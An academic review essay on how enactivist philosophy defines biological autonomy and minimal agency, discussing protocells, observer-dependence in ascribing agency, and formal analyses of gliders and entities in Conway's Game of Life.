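F is food and W is waste. Each turn of the cycle takes in one molecule of F, turns one molecule of A into two, and releases one W and one M. The M molecules form a membrane, which keeps the other molecules together and controls how fast food enters. If M forms too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it. If food enters too fast, the cell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the cycle runs down.

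The argument from precariousness to norms begins with the processes in the cell, which would run down without one another. The network they form therefore continues only under certain conditions, such as a suitable flow of food. Some of the things the cell might do help to secure those conditions and others don't, so there is something it ought to do to continue existing. As Jonas put it, for a metabolism, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

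The last step is the disputed one. A candle flame also sustains itself, but few people would say that it ought to melt more wax when the wax runs low. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo draw on Wittgenstein to argue that attributing norms to agents with no social life is deeply paradoxical. They think dispositions often explain living processes better. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and salt that stays dry has not made a mistake. Likewise, a bacterium may be disposed to swim towards whatever triggers its sugar receptors, and when it swims into a poison that triggers them, this disposition is working as usual.

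Describing the cell by its dispositions does leave something out, because the swim destroys the system that has the disposition, whereas staying dry makes no difference to what holds the salt together. But this difference shows only that the cell must meet certain conditions to continue existing. Whether it *ought* to meet them depends on how much "ought" is taken to imply. If a norm must be something one can recognise and try to follow, a protocell has no norms.

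Another drawback of survival as a standard is that a cell stops existing when it dies, so if death were the only failure, no living thing would ever have failed at anything. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, address this with a model of a minimal metabolism coupled to a mechanism that climbs chemical gradients. They find a viable region and a *precarious* region, where the system is still running but will tend to die unless its environment changes. Their *normative field* gives the environmental change that would return the system to the viable region.

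Suppose a healthy cell can maintain itself in water with 3 units of food, but a depleted cell needs 5 because it absorbs food more slowly. In water with 4 units, the healthy cell is safe and the depleted one is slowly dying. For the depleted cell, the normative field is an increase of 1 unit. By this standard, the cell does well if it swims towards richer water and badly if it swims away, and in either case it is still alive when a biologist makes the comparison. In *Organizational Accounts of Malfunction* (2025), Barandiaran uses the field to grade the parts of an organism. A part that pushes in the right direction but too slowly is subfunctional, one that does not push in the right direction is malfunctional, and one that has no effect is nonfunctional.

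### The full definition and goals beyond survival

Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas by defining a system as an agent for a particular coupling with its environment if and only if it meets two requirements.

1. S is an open autonomous system. Its processes form a closed and precarious network, in almost the same sense as in Di Paolo and Thompson's test. Its environment consists of the outside processes that can affect it and that it affects. S needs certain conditions, which its organisation specifies and which depend on that environment.
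2. S modulates the coupling adaptively. It alters the constraints on the coupling, and this alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that constitute S.

Individuality and normativity come from the first requirement, and interactional asymmetry comes from the second. Two vesicles can count as one system under the first requirement, as they can under Di Paolo and Thompson's test, when one merely lives off the other.

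The phrase "for a particular coupling" means that, on this definition, whether something is an agent depends on the interaction in question. A bacterium may be an agent when it swims towards sugar but not when water seeps through its membrane.

A biologist can see a bacterium moving through space, but Barandiaran and colleagues note that the bacterium has access only to a chemical concentration that rises and falls as its flagella turn, and has no notion of its own movement.

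The diver is a difficult case for the second requirement. Her leap has to help maintain some of the processes that constitute her, but jumping off a cliff for fun does nothing for her metabolism and may well kill her. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by not limiting autonomy to metabolism. The processes in the network can also be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensation and movement, or social habits. Behaviour can then serve to maintain a habit or keep a person's conduct coherent, and these norms can differ from those of survival. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) develops this idea by describing people as meshes of habits, whose particular goals belong to a network of interests and plans that ultimately rests on preserving their identity.

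On this view, someone who dives every summer may be maintaining a habit, and perhaps her idea of who she is. If someone dives only once, on a whim, a defender can still say that she was maintaining her identity as a spontaneous person. But if every goal counts as preserving an identity, the theory rules nothing out. It has content only where a psychologist can describe the habit separately from the goal and show that the habit fades without practice and that the behaviour in question prevents this.

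The words "some of the processes" are also a problem. Smoking helps maintain a smoker's habit but damages his lungs. Under the definition, it counts as adaptive if the network includes both the habit and the lungs, but probably not if the system is the body alone.

Critics have also attacked the link between an agent's norms and its own maintenance. Mojica argues in *The enactive naturalization of normativity* that a self-maintaining system sets the criteria for judging an interaction, but that this system need not be the agent that interacts. This view is attractive for cases like the honeybee. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, so it is hard to see which of its own processes the sting maintains, but the sting does help to protect the colony. Barrett objects that norms based on viability are purely proscriptive, because they specify what an organism should avoid but not what it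 should pursue. A composer choosing between two endings for a song will survive either one, and so, most likely, will her habits. Barandiaran and colleagues define only *minimal* agency and leave intentions and plans to later work. That limit is reasonable, but it leaves much of what people do largely unexplained.

### A self-maintaining habit in a simulated robot

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the definition to something other than a metabolism. He simulated a simple robot and connected its sensors and motors to an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium", which records how they change together. When the robot enters a state like an earlier one, the medium steers it towards doing what it did before. Repetition strengthens the record, and unused parts fade. A pattern of movement can therefore last if it keeps leading the robot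 back to the states in which the pattern occurs.

Woolford and Egbert (2022), who worked with the same medium, describe a habit as a precarious structure of activity that keeps reproducing the conditions for its own performance. They compare habit's place in mental life to the cell's place in biology.

Egbert argues that certain structures in his simulation qualify as autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their own viability. The individual is the pattern of activity, not the robot. The pattern could die out while the robot still worked perfectly, so its norms differ from any that an engineer would set for the robot. The simulation clearly illustrates a norm unrelated to staying alive. It is weaker evidence that anything in the simulation is an agent, because the records fade by a rule that a programmer wrote, and Di Paolo and Thompson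 deny that this kind of decay is precariousness.

Egbert then compares the way these structures adapt with two forms of *chemotaxis*, the movement of a cell along a chemical gradient. In the metabolism-independent form, the steering mechanism responds to a chemical the same way whatever the state of the cell's metabolism. In the metabolism-based form, it responds to how well the metabolism is running. The difference matters for interactional asymmetry because Barandiaran and colleagues require the agent as a whole to modulate its coupling. They argue that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the rest of the agent is an external constraint on it. Stapleton and Froese therefore give metabolism-independent chemotaxis as an example that fails the condition.

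The bacterium swimming toward sugar, the enactive literature's stock example of an agent, seems not to be an agent under this condition, because the simplified cell steers by metabolism-independent chemotaxis. The bacterium that qualifies in *Defining Agency* is one whose swimming depends on its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues list the status of reflexes among their unsolved problems, since a reflex can protect an animal and still operate independently of the rest of its body. Relaxing the condition to accept any mechanism that the metabolism builds and powers would readmit many of the subsystems they wanted to exclude.

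### Agency as an emergent form of organisation

In his 2025 restatement, Barandiaran keeps the three conditions but renames the second "causal asymmetry". The new name is surprising because the 2009 paper set out to avoid the difficulties of causation. In practice, he still describes an agent as a system that modulates its coupling, and he still counts tremors as movements a person produces without acting.

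Barandiaran adds an account of how such a system could arise from ordinary physics. A rock persists because of the forces between its parts, but it does no work if left alone. A tornado persists through a continuous flow of matter and energy, and its large-scale pattern helps keep the air moving in that pattern. This is a rudimentary kind of self-maintenance, but the tornado cannot counteract changes in the weather. Networks of chemical reactions can go further because different molecules make different contributions. A new molecule that happens to speed up the reactions that produce it will become more common, so the network can retain useful accidents. When such a network also regulates its exchanges with the environment, as a protocell does through its membrane, he calls it a basic autonomous agent.

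He calls this *organisational emergence* and contrasts it with the *structural emergence* of crystals or traffic jams, in which a general law connects the pattern to its parts and circumstances. He concedes that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A large thunderstorm, for example, has distinct parts and some history, but it is short-lived and adapts very little. Some systems are therefore borderline agents, and an observer who wants a yes or no answer about them has to choose where to draw the line.

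Barandiaran also defends agency against philosophers who regard it as a convenient fiction. The size of a sieve's holes explains why only fine flour falls through, and one needs to know very little about the path of each grain. In the same way, he argues, an organism's organisation explains what it does by selecting among countless small fluctuations in its parts. He accepts that this organisation is nothing more than all the parts and all their relations. His argument therefore supports the view that organisation explains behaviour better than a list of particles would, which is close to Dennett's view of real patterns. He and Dennett differ over cases in which the pattern is present without the organisation. People watching shapes move on a screen readily say that one is trying to catch another. Barandiaran calls this an incorrect attribution, however well it describes the movements, because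 the shapes do not produce or sustain themselves.

Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition that would settle such questions almost automatically. Given equations with unlabelled symbols, a scientist should be able to find the system, its norms and its agency without further interpretation. The protocell shows how close their definition comes to this goal. From the three reactions alone, she could discover that A, B and C produce one another in a loop, that nothing in the loop produces F, and that W contributes nothing to it. She would also put M outside the loop, because the reactions do not show that the other molecules would drift apart without a membrane. Once somebody added that fact and the reaction rates, she could calculate which flows of food keep the cell going. But she would still have to decide whether the membrane's permeability is a variable or a condition that the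 cell modulates, because the equations do not determine this.

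## How the choice of frame changes who the agent is

The choice between variables and conditions is only one of the choices that an observer makes before she can apply the 2009 definition. Cummins concentrates on an earlier one, the choice of which system to look at. He takes three of the cases with which Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate their conditions, questions how they framed each one, and adds a case of his own. He concludes that agency is a different concept from autonomy and that it involves the observer more deeply. The original verdicts were these:

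| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| A bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

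### The kitten and the cat family

When a cat moves her kitten closer to her, this serves one of the kitten's own norms, since a kitten that gets too cold will die. But Barandiaran and colleagues deny that the kitten is acting, because its mother moved it and she is part of its environment. They say the same of a patient whose doctor operates on him.

Cummins redraws the boundary around the whole family of a mother cat and her kittens. The mother is now part of the system, so the source of the movement lies inside it, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. Cummins argues that neither this verdict nor the original one makes sense until somebody has said which system is being judged. He does not claim that the family is an agent or that the original verdict was wrong. In a footnote he admits that the family may be a poor candidate for autonomy, which would weaken the example, but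 he thinks the general lesson about framing would still hold.

Under a strict test for closure, the family is a poor candidate for an autonomous agent. A newborn kitten cannot live without milk, and its mother soon stops producing milk if nothing suckles. Suckling, milk production and the kitten's metabolism therefore form a loop in which each process would eventually stop without the others. The mother's own metabolism supports this loop but does not depend on it, since she would survive losing her litter. If every process in a closed network must depend, directly or indirectly, on every other, the network includes the kitten and the mother's milk production but leaves out most of the mother. The whole family qualifies under the looser condition in the 2009 definition, which also joins two vesicles when only one depends on the other.

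An agent must also modulate its coupling with its environment. Moving a kitten towards its mother happens inside the family, so it is not obviously an interaction with the environment. A defender of Cummins could answer that a kitten pressed against its mother loses less heat to the air, which changes how the family exchanges heat with its surroundings. But Barandiaran and colleagues require the modulation to come from the system as a whole, and here it may come from the mother alone.

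If the kitten had cried and its mother had responded, the movement would have come from an exchange between the two, which would strengthen the case for treating the family as the agent. The exchange would also cast doubt on the original verdict, because a kitten that can summon its mother modulates its own coupling with the environment through her.

The observer chooses whether to ask about the kitten or the family, but the answers depend on facts about cats and do not contradict each other. McGann notes in *Situated Agency* that the individuality condition allows individuals to overlap. The example therefore supports the selection claim, that observers choose which system to study, but not the claim that there is no fact about agents without an observer.

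### Whose tremor is it?

Barandiaran and colleagues accept that someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor but say that the tremor serves no norm of hers. Cummins thinks they attribute the tremor to the wrong system. They identify the system as the body in one place and the person in another, and he thinks neither fits. A tremor arises when a part of the body that normally settles into a steady state begins to oscillate. He compares it to a male praying mantis that keeps mating after losing its head, an example he says he took from a Tom Waits song.

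He is probably right about the tremor. Electrical stimulation of a small region deep in the brain often reduces it, which would be hard to explain if the whole body were responsible. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept the correction, since they say elsewhere in their paper that a local mechanism running in isolation does not amount to an agent driving itself. By that rule, the tremor fails the interactional asymmetry condition as well as the normativity condition, so the "yes" in the table looks like a mistake, though the person is not acting whether the entry is right or wrong.

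Drawing the smaller boundary around the trembling circuit does not reveal a new agent either. Cummins takes the oscillation as evidence of an underlying system, but a neurologist would need separate evidence that the circuit was autonomous. A pendulum also oscillates, and its parts do not produce or maintain one another.

Cummins's correction also presupposes that some boundaries suit a movement better than others. Otherwise, he could not say that his opponents had chosen badly. The case again supports the selection claim and adds that a selection can be mistaken.

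He thinks confusing the body with the person is a much more serious problem than the question of where the tremor belongs. Suppose a woman puts her shaking hand in her pocket before a job interview. Her body gains nothing from this, and a physiologist who considered only her body could describe the movement but not explain it. She hides her hand because she is concerned about how the interviewers will see her. An observer therefore needs different frames to explain the tremor and the attempt to hide it, even though both involve the same hand.

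### Osmosis and verbs of action

In osmosis, water moves through a membrane towards the side with more dissolved material. This movement may help a cell, but Barandiaran and colleagues say the cell is not doing anything, because its organisation does not produce the asymmetry.

Cummins agrees that the cell is the obvious system here but objects to the wording of the condition, which requires an agent to "modulate" its coupling. A reader who learns that something has modulated a property naturally looks for a modulator, and if the verb already implies an agent, it cannot help to define one. Cummins says only that the condition "seems to become circular". He sees the same danger in Stuart Kauffman's definition of an agent as a system that does something on its own behalf, since doing implies a doer.

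Something can be the subject of an active verb without being an agent. Clouds modulate the sunlight that reaches a field, for example, but nobody considers them agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also state that their definition is not circular. A biologist can look for the change in constraints that they call modulation without using any verb of action.

Suppose two cells take in water at the same rate. One has a leaky membrane, while the other has channels that narrow when it swells. As long as neither cell changes size, a biologist cannot tell them apart by the flow of water. When she moves both into purer water, the first swells until it bursts. The second swells a little, its channels narrow, and it survives. She can report, without referring to an agent, that the width of the second cell's channels depends on the cell's size.

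If the circularity were real, calling a cell the active source would only repeat the observer's decision to treat it as an agent. That would support the description claim, that words such as "goal" and "action" refer to nothing in a system's own operation. The definition of modulation avoids this circularity. It lets the modeller treat the channels' width as a variable or as a condition, but the second cell survives either way.

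### Doubles tennis and the setting of an action

Cummins's own example is tennis, which the 2009 table does not classify. In a doubles match he distinguishes three domains: one player's body, the pair who make up a team, and the four players who together produce the game. Some features of the match make most sense in each. He thinks that one could describe the single player or the pair as an agent, but he sees no way to describe the four together as an agent. He offers this as his own impression and gives no test for it.

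During a rally, each return depends on a stroke from the other side of the net, and the rally ends if either pair stops hitting the ball back. Because this loop runs through both pairs, the four players together are a better candidate for closure than a single pair, even though Cummins considers the pair a better candidate for agency. This seems to support his separation of closure from agency, since an observer looking for closed networks and an observer looking for striving would pick out different systems in the same match.

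But the difference may lie in what the players are doing. In a match, each pair tries to end the rally in its own favour, so the four do not regulate it together. In a friendly warm-up, all four try to keep the ball in play, and they hit more gently when one of them struggles. A defender of the 2009 definition could call the four a single agent during the warm-up. An observer can tell the two apart without sympathising with anybody, by watching whether players take easy chances to win the point.

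McGann would add the court, the rules and the customs of the game. He argues that agency occurs in situations, not inside individuals, although the situations must contain agents. He draws on the psychologist Roger Barker, who began recording in the 1940s how people in a small American town spent their ordinary days. Barker's group expected most behaviour to be a response to another person's action, but only about half of it was. They could predict some aspects of a child's behaviour better from whether she was in a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game than from her individual tendencies. Barker called such places, together with their usual patterns of activity, *behaviour settings*.

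For McGann, the standards for an action's success also lie partly outside the person. Whether a tailor's cut is good or bad depends on the cloth, the garment, her tools and the fashions of the coming months, and no plan in her head contains all of this.

Barker's evidence shows that settings influence behaviour, but not that the norms belong to the settings. The tide predicts where gulls will feed, but the norm of feeding belongs to the gulls, because they go hungry if they fail. Barandiaran and colleagues have a similar answer for social norms. A norm may originate outside a person, but she adopts it, succeeds or fails by it, and bears the consequences for her identity. A tailor who misjudges the fashion loses customers, and perhaps her reputation as a good tailor. This answer works less well for someone who breaks a rule she has never accepted, such as a visitor who talks loudly in a library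 and fails only by the library's standard.

According to McGann, observers' interests, skills and surroundings affect what they notice, and a person may be following private intentions, filling a social role and responding to a room all at once. He therefore doubts that one description will often capture everything somebody is doing. An observer may need to spend a long time with a person, and may have to overrule what she says about herself if her behaviour contradicts it. But he denies that ascriptions of agency are arbitrary or merely convenient, because the norms at work limit which accounts make sense. His argument supports only the selection claim and the idea that several descriptions can be correct at once, and he doesn't intend it to support more.

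### Taking sides

Cummins uses his examples to distinguish being disinterested from being independent of the observer. An observer can and should ascribe autonomy disinterestedly, by testing for closure without caring whether the network survives, but her result still depends on her frame.

He says that to ascribe agency, the observer must also treat some of the system's relations to its surroundings as having value. A bacterium may bump into both a sugar molecule and a grain of sand, but the sugar matters to it in a way that the sand does not. By saying so, the observer takes the bacterium's side and expresses "a degree of empathy, however slight".

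Cummins conflates two ways of taking a system's side. One is to use the system as the reference point for judging what is good or bad, and the other is to wish it well. A pharmacologist developing an antibiotic works out what a bacterium needs so that she can deprive it of that. She takes its side in the first sense but not the second. Cummins's talk of empathy requires wishing the system well, but his argument supports only using it as a reference point.

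He also says that the value he means is "grounded in system identity". If so, an observer who has identified the system has no further choice about what is good for it, at least in the sense of what keeps it going. Agency would then depend on the observer no more than autonomy does.

Cummins's argument is stronger on the consequences of ascribing agency. People use the concept to decide who has rights and who is responsible for what. In his example, a cardiologist who treats a heart attack can ignore the question of whose values define the heart's function, but a rehabilitation worker who helps the same patient return to his family and his job may not be able to. The patient's body might need rest while his family needs his wages, and the worker can't use a test for closure to decide which should come first. She has to take a side, but the needs she chooses between existed before she arrived.

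At one point Cummins goes further and writes that agency, as people attribute it to different places, "brings into being first this subject and now that". Read literally, this is the no-fact claim, which neither the four cases nor the argument about empathy establishes.

### Purposes in the cell or in the description

The discussion so far has assumed that a bacterium has needs for an observer to discover. Maturana and Varela's early work casts doubt on this, at least if a need implies a purpose. In a passage that Cummins quotes, they argue that people who assign a purpose to a machine are considering it in some wider context. A corkscrew, for example, has a purpose only where there are bottles and people who want to open them, and examining the metal would not reveal it. Maturana and Varela say the same of organisms and call *teleonomy* an artifice of description. De Jesus (2022) recounts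 in *Enacting Enaction-Enaction Enacted* that biologists had introduced this word in the 1950s to describe goal-directed behaviour without implying that nature has goals.

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) traces to Immanuel Kant the habit of treating purpose as something the observer adds. Kant saw that the parts of an organism exist for the sake of one another and produce one another. *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness* (Gambarotto and Mossio, 2022) explains that this troubled him because he thought science could explain a whole only by its parts, whereas in an organism the whole also determines the parts. He concluded that investigators have to judge organisms *as if* they had purposes, without claiming that they do.

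By 2002 Varela had changed his position. Weber and Varela argue that purpose is a real biological feature, inseparable from the process by which a living thing establishes its own identity. Segall (2026), in *Revitalizing the Life Sciences*, quotes their remark that the status of purpose decides "the character of our whole theory of animate nature".

Varela's new position owes much to Jonas. As De Jesus explains, Jonas thought that metabolism puts every organism in a predicament. The organism keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, but to do so it must keep taking in matter and energy from them, and they may also destroy it. Jonas called this condition *needful freedom*. He argued that events are no longer neutral for anything in this condition, because some help it to continue and others threaten it.

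A follower of the early Maturana could reply that Jonas supplies the context in which an event counts as a threat. Gambarotto and Mossio offer an answer based on where the causal loop from a thing's effects back to its existence closes. A corkscrew exists because of what it does, but only because people who want bottles opened make corkscrews. Its loop runs through other beings with their own goals, so its purpose is *extrinsic*. An organism's purpose is *intrinsic* because its loop closes within the organism.

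Gambarotto and Mossio describe this loop in terms of *constraints*, structures that direct a flow of energy and matter. An enzyme, for example, directs chemical reactions in a cell, and the cell uses the products of such reactions to replace its enzymes. In an organism, many constraints depend on one another in this way. They contrast this with the water cycle, in which water evaporates, falls as rain and flows back to the sea. This is also a loop, but external conditions such as sunlight and the shape of the land are enough to determine it.

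If they are right, the argument about wider contexts holds for corkscrews but not for cells, because an observer has to look beyond the corkscrew to find what it is for but can find the cell's loop in the cell. The loop also requires no intention, no vital force, and no future event causing an earlier one. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends a similar approach by allowing for more than one kind of causation, so that mechanism and purpose can belong to the same causal network.

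Gambarotto and Mossio write that a system's conditions of existence "can legitimately be understood as the goal of its activities", but they do not show that anyone must call this a purpose. A biologist who prefers the word "teleonomy" can agree with everything they say about enzymes and still decline to use "purpose". De Jesus attributes a position of this sort to Villalobos and Ward, who hold that autopoiesis gives an organism teleonomy at best. The description claim therefore holds only in a weak form, that the facts do not force anyone to use the vocabulary of purpose. The original claim fails because "purpose", as Gambarotto and Mossio define it, picks out something in a system's operation that a system can have or lack.

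They also point out that enactivists usually take this part of the argument for granted. They divide research on autonomy into *organizationism*, which explains how parts can make up a purposive whole, and enactivism, which starts from purposive organisms and uses them to explain behaviour and thought. They associate the first with Kant and the second with Hegel, who held that an organism's purpose can explain other things even if nobody has explained that purpose in terms of the organism's parts. They treat the two approaches as closely related and do not ask enactivists to change.

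The difference matters to the dispute about observers, however. An enactivist who presupposes purposes because they make behaviour intelligible is arguing much as Dennett does, from the success of a way of describing things. To claim more than Dennett, she also needs the organizationists' explanation.

### Does it take a living being to recognise life?

Many enactivists also argue that people can recognise striving in other creatures because they know from their own experience what it is to need something and strive for it. In a passage that Cummins quotes, Thompson says that concepts such as organism and autopoiesis are "available only to an embodied mind" that has experienced its own living body.

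It is hard to believe that only a living being could understand autopoiesis. A computer with no experience of hunger could sort the results of a biologist's interventions and search them for a closed network. Cummins also has doubts, and thinks an alien intelligence might well recognise tornadoes and flames as individuals if it could observe them on a roughly human scale of time and space. He is unsure whether autonomy and agency are both concepts that only a living being can understand. Agency is the more plausible candidate, because it is difficult to say what striving is without drawing on one's own experience of it.

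Yet how someone acquires a concept does not determine what it applies to. A child may learn what pain is only by being hurt, but other people's pain does not depend on her. If Thompson is right, lifeless observers would miss agents that exist anyway. His argument is about who can recognise an agent, and none of the three claims about observers is about that. It even counts against the no-fact claim, since there must be an agent to recognise.

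Experience is also an unreliable guide to which things strive. People who see a chase in moving shapes, which are not striving, may fail to recognize striving in moss. The obvious way to correct both mistakes is to find out whether the thing maintains itself.

Jonas's second argument, as De Jesus presents it, is that humans plainly have an inner life and are continuous with other organisms through evolution, so other organisms, from the simplest up, must have one too. But humans also descend from creatures without bones, which need not have had anything bone-like. Common descent is a good reason to look for precursors of human experience, but it does not show how far back they go.

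De Jesus finds a further tension in Thompson's work, which treats autonomy both as an intrinsic property of living things and as a heuristic notion. On De Jesus's reading, the heuristic use makes autonomy an epistemic concept, one that concerns how scientists know things. Organisms then have fixed properties, scientists view them from various changeable perspectives, and whatever a scientist attributes to an organism refers back to the scientist. De Jesus thinks this reproduces the division between nature and culture that enactivists want to overcome.

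Thompson can avoid the inconsistency by distinguishing the concept of autonomy from the property. Scientists can choose whether to use the concept, but their choice doesn't affect whether a cell's processes depend on one another. Read this way, Thompson's remarks support the selection claim and the weak version of the description claim, which concerns the choice of vocabulary.

This reply would not satisfy De Jesus, because it relies on the separation between knowing and being that he questions. In a footnote he asks whether scientific methods might help to bring about the objects they study, an idea he takes from science and technology studies. In one sense they clearly do, since a biologist who grows cells in a dish for years affects what those cells become. But she affects them with nutrients and an incubator, and describing the cells differently would not keep them alive.

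## Calculating the boundaries of patterns and organisms

A biologist who grows cells in a dish cannot record everything they do, so she has to choose what to measure before she can look for a cell's edge. In a simulated world, the programmer has written all the laws and a computer can track every component. If anyone can calculate a boundary without making choices of their own, they should be able to do it there. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has been testing this idea since 2004 on one small pattern in the Game of Life.

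### Which cells belong to a glider

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells. Each cell is ON or OFF and has eight neighbours. At each update, an OFF cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are ON. An ON cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are ON, and otherwise switches off. A *glider* is a pattern of five ON cells that recovers its shape after four updates, one cell further along a diagonal.

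People who play with the Game of Life usually apply the name only to the ON cells. Beer argues in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) that this leaves something out, because the ON cells change in the right way only if the cells around them are OFF. He therefore counts every OFF cell next to an ON cell as part of the glider. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, gives the total as five ON cells and seventeen OFF cells. In this drawing, # is an ON cell, o is an OFF cell that belongs to the glider, and a dot is a cell outside it:

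```
. o o o .
. o # o o
o o o # o
o # # # o
o o o o o
```

The top ON cell has only one ON neighbour, so it will switch off. The second cell in the third row is OFF and has three ON neighbours, so it will switch on. A stray ON cell nearby could change either count.

In 2014 Beer had not yet proved that these cells form a closed network. Ten years later Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul published the whole network in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. Each process in the network takes in the states of a three-by-three block of cells and produces a new state for the middle cell. One process enables another if the state it produces is among those the other takes in. At the glider's edge, some of the nine states belong to the surroundings and count as unknown in the network.

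A glider has 16 possible configurations, because it has two shapes, each of which can face four ways and has a mirror image. The network contains 352 processes, one for each of the 22 cells in each configuration, and 5,912 links between them. Of these processes, 32 receive links but send none, so they fall outside the closed network. These processes involve cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves.

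Beer and his co-authors recover the glider's shape, though not which way it is rotated or reflected, from the list of links, which includes no positions on the grid. They can do this because each process fixes how nine cells lie relative to one another, so the processes fit together like pieces of a jigsaw. The arrows between the vesicle's processes did not specify relative positions, so its closed network had no definite edge.

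### What a glider can survive

Twenty-four cells surround the glider. Since each can be ON or OFF, they have 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible patterns. Beer tried all of them on each of the glider's two shapes, with the rest of the grid empty. One shape, the "wedge", survived 72,440 of them and the other, the "rocket", survived 22,496. More than 99.5% of the patterns destroyed each shape.

The patterns that a glider survives fall into six classes, according to how they change its shape and orientation. Patterns in the same class have exactly the same effect on the glider, however different they look to a person. Beer writes that these classes exist because there is a glider, and are not objective properties of the Game of Life. They depend on the glider just as sugar is food only because of the bacterium. Anyone who used Beer's definition of a glider would find the same classes, so they don't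 depend on him in the same way. Beer and colleagues later derived the same results from the network of processes, without trying every pattern.

Beer's definition does include several decisions that the rules of the Game of Life do not make for him:

- He counts the OFF cells as part of the glider, as well as the ON cells.
- He treats gliders that face different ways as being in different states, but ignores where they are on the grid. If he had ignored direction and mirror images too, there would be two states instead of 16, and four classes of survivable pattern instead of six.
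- He counts a later glider as the same one if it lies entirely within the region that the earlier glider could have affected.
- He says that a glider has ceased to exist if anything disrupts its organisation, even for a single update.

Beer has good reason to include the OFF cells, because the glider's next state depends on them. The number of states depends on how much detail one wants, and a finer count doesn't contradict a coarser one. The other two decisions are harder to defend as discoveries. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, illustrates a *block*, a square of four ON cells that normally never changes. Its surroundings switch on two cells in its border, and the ordinary block returns at the next update. Under Beer's strict rule, one block has perished and another has replaced it. Beer and his co-authors acknowledge that they could instead have counted a pattern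 as surviving if it recovers immediately, and that their result is therefore "still partially observer dependent".

Here two observers could agree about the state of every cell at every moment and still disagree about whether a glider had survived, and neither would have better evidence. This is the closest the glider studies come to supporting the no-fact claim, but the disagreement is only about what to call a brief interruption. Neither observer could say that a glider had survived if all its cells had switched off permanently.

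The calculation also uses permissive criteria. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that blocks meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis, a closed network and a boundary that the network produces. In an exchange in The Observer, an online newsletter about autopoiesis, Conor Doherty agreed that a block is organisationally closed but called it "more like a rock" because it has nothing equivalent to a metabolism. He and Beer disagree about what autopoiesis requires rather than about the cells, so further calculation on the grid would not settle the question.

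A boundary doesn't make the glider an agent either. Di Paolo has argued that autopoiesis by itself only distinguishes survival from disintegration, and that an organism must also regulate itself when it is in danger. Beer replies that each disturbance a glider survives changes what it can survive next, so its states already amount to different valuations of its situation. But an undisturbed glider alternates between the sturdier wedge and the more fragile rocket at every update, whatever is nearby, and that doesn't look like regulation.

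### Patterns whose parts make one another likely

Beer started with a pattern that people had already noticed and named. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for a rule that would find such patterns without anyone having to notice them first. He considers systems of variables that change step by step according to fixed probabilities, a class that includes the Game of Life.

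Many methods search for structures at one moment, then search again at the next. When two gliders collide and one emerges, these methods have no rule for deciding whether it is one of the original two. Biehl avoids matching one moment with the next by evaluating patterns that extend through time. He defines a pattern as particular cells at particular times, with their values.

He proposes that a pattern is an *entity* if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To test this, one divides the pattern *x* into parts *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and calculates

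log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₖ)) ].

The result is zero if the parts are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. One repeats the calculation for every way of dividing the pattern and keeps the smallest result, which must be above zero.

Biehl applies his measure to two cells that never change and don't influence each other. Each is equally likely to start ON or OFF. In the first pattern, the left cell is ON at steps 1 and 2. The whole pattern has a probability of 1/2, and so does each part. Dividing the whole's probability by the product of the parts' probabilities gives 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the pattern is an entity. A larger pattern also includes the right cell being ON at step 1, and has a probability of 1/4. Dividing this pattern between the two cells gives parts whose probabilities multiply to 1/2 × 1/2, which is also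 1/4. The smallest result is therefore zero, and the larger pattern is not an entity.

The measure separates the two cells, as it should. But the left cell's values at steps 1 and 3 also form an entity, even without step 2, and so do its values at steps 2 and 3 and at all three steps. One unchanging cell yields four overlapping entities, so anyone who wants to talk about the cell as a single entity has to choose one of them.

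An observer has to supply the probabilities as well. The Game of Life involves no chance, so a pattern's probability depends on how likely each starting grid is. Beer calculates that in a random grid where each cell is ON with probability *p*, the initial density of gliders is 16*p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁷. Gliders are about 32 times as common when *p* is 0.23 as when it is 0.5. A biologist could estimate such probabilities by observing nature, but somebody has to choose them for a simulated grid.

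Biehl argues that any definition of entities must allow for three things that gliders do: extend over several cells and times, move from some cells to others, and take a different form or not appear at all if the grid starts differently. A definition that ruled these out would exclude known examples of the lifelike patterns it was meant to cover. He therefore objects to the common practice of modelling an agent as a fixed set of variables, since a glider would soon move out of any fixed set of cells. Many definitions meet these requirements, however, and Biehl says that which one to use is "a matter of choice".

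Biehl's definition of action gives observers a different role. An entity acts at a given time if its surroundings at that time could also have occurred with another entity that would do something different next. An observer elsewhere in the system therefore cannot tell from those surroundings alone what the entity is about to do. That observer has limited information, whereas Biehl can see the whole system when he defines the action.

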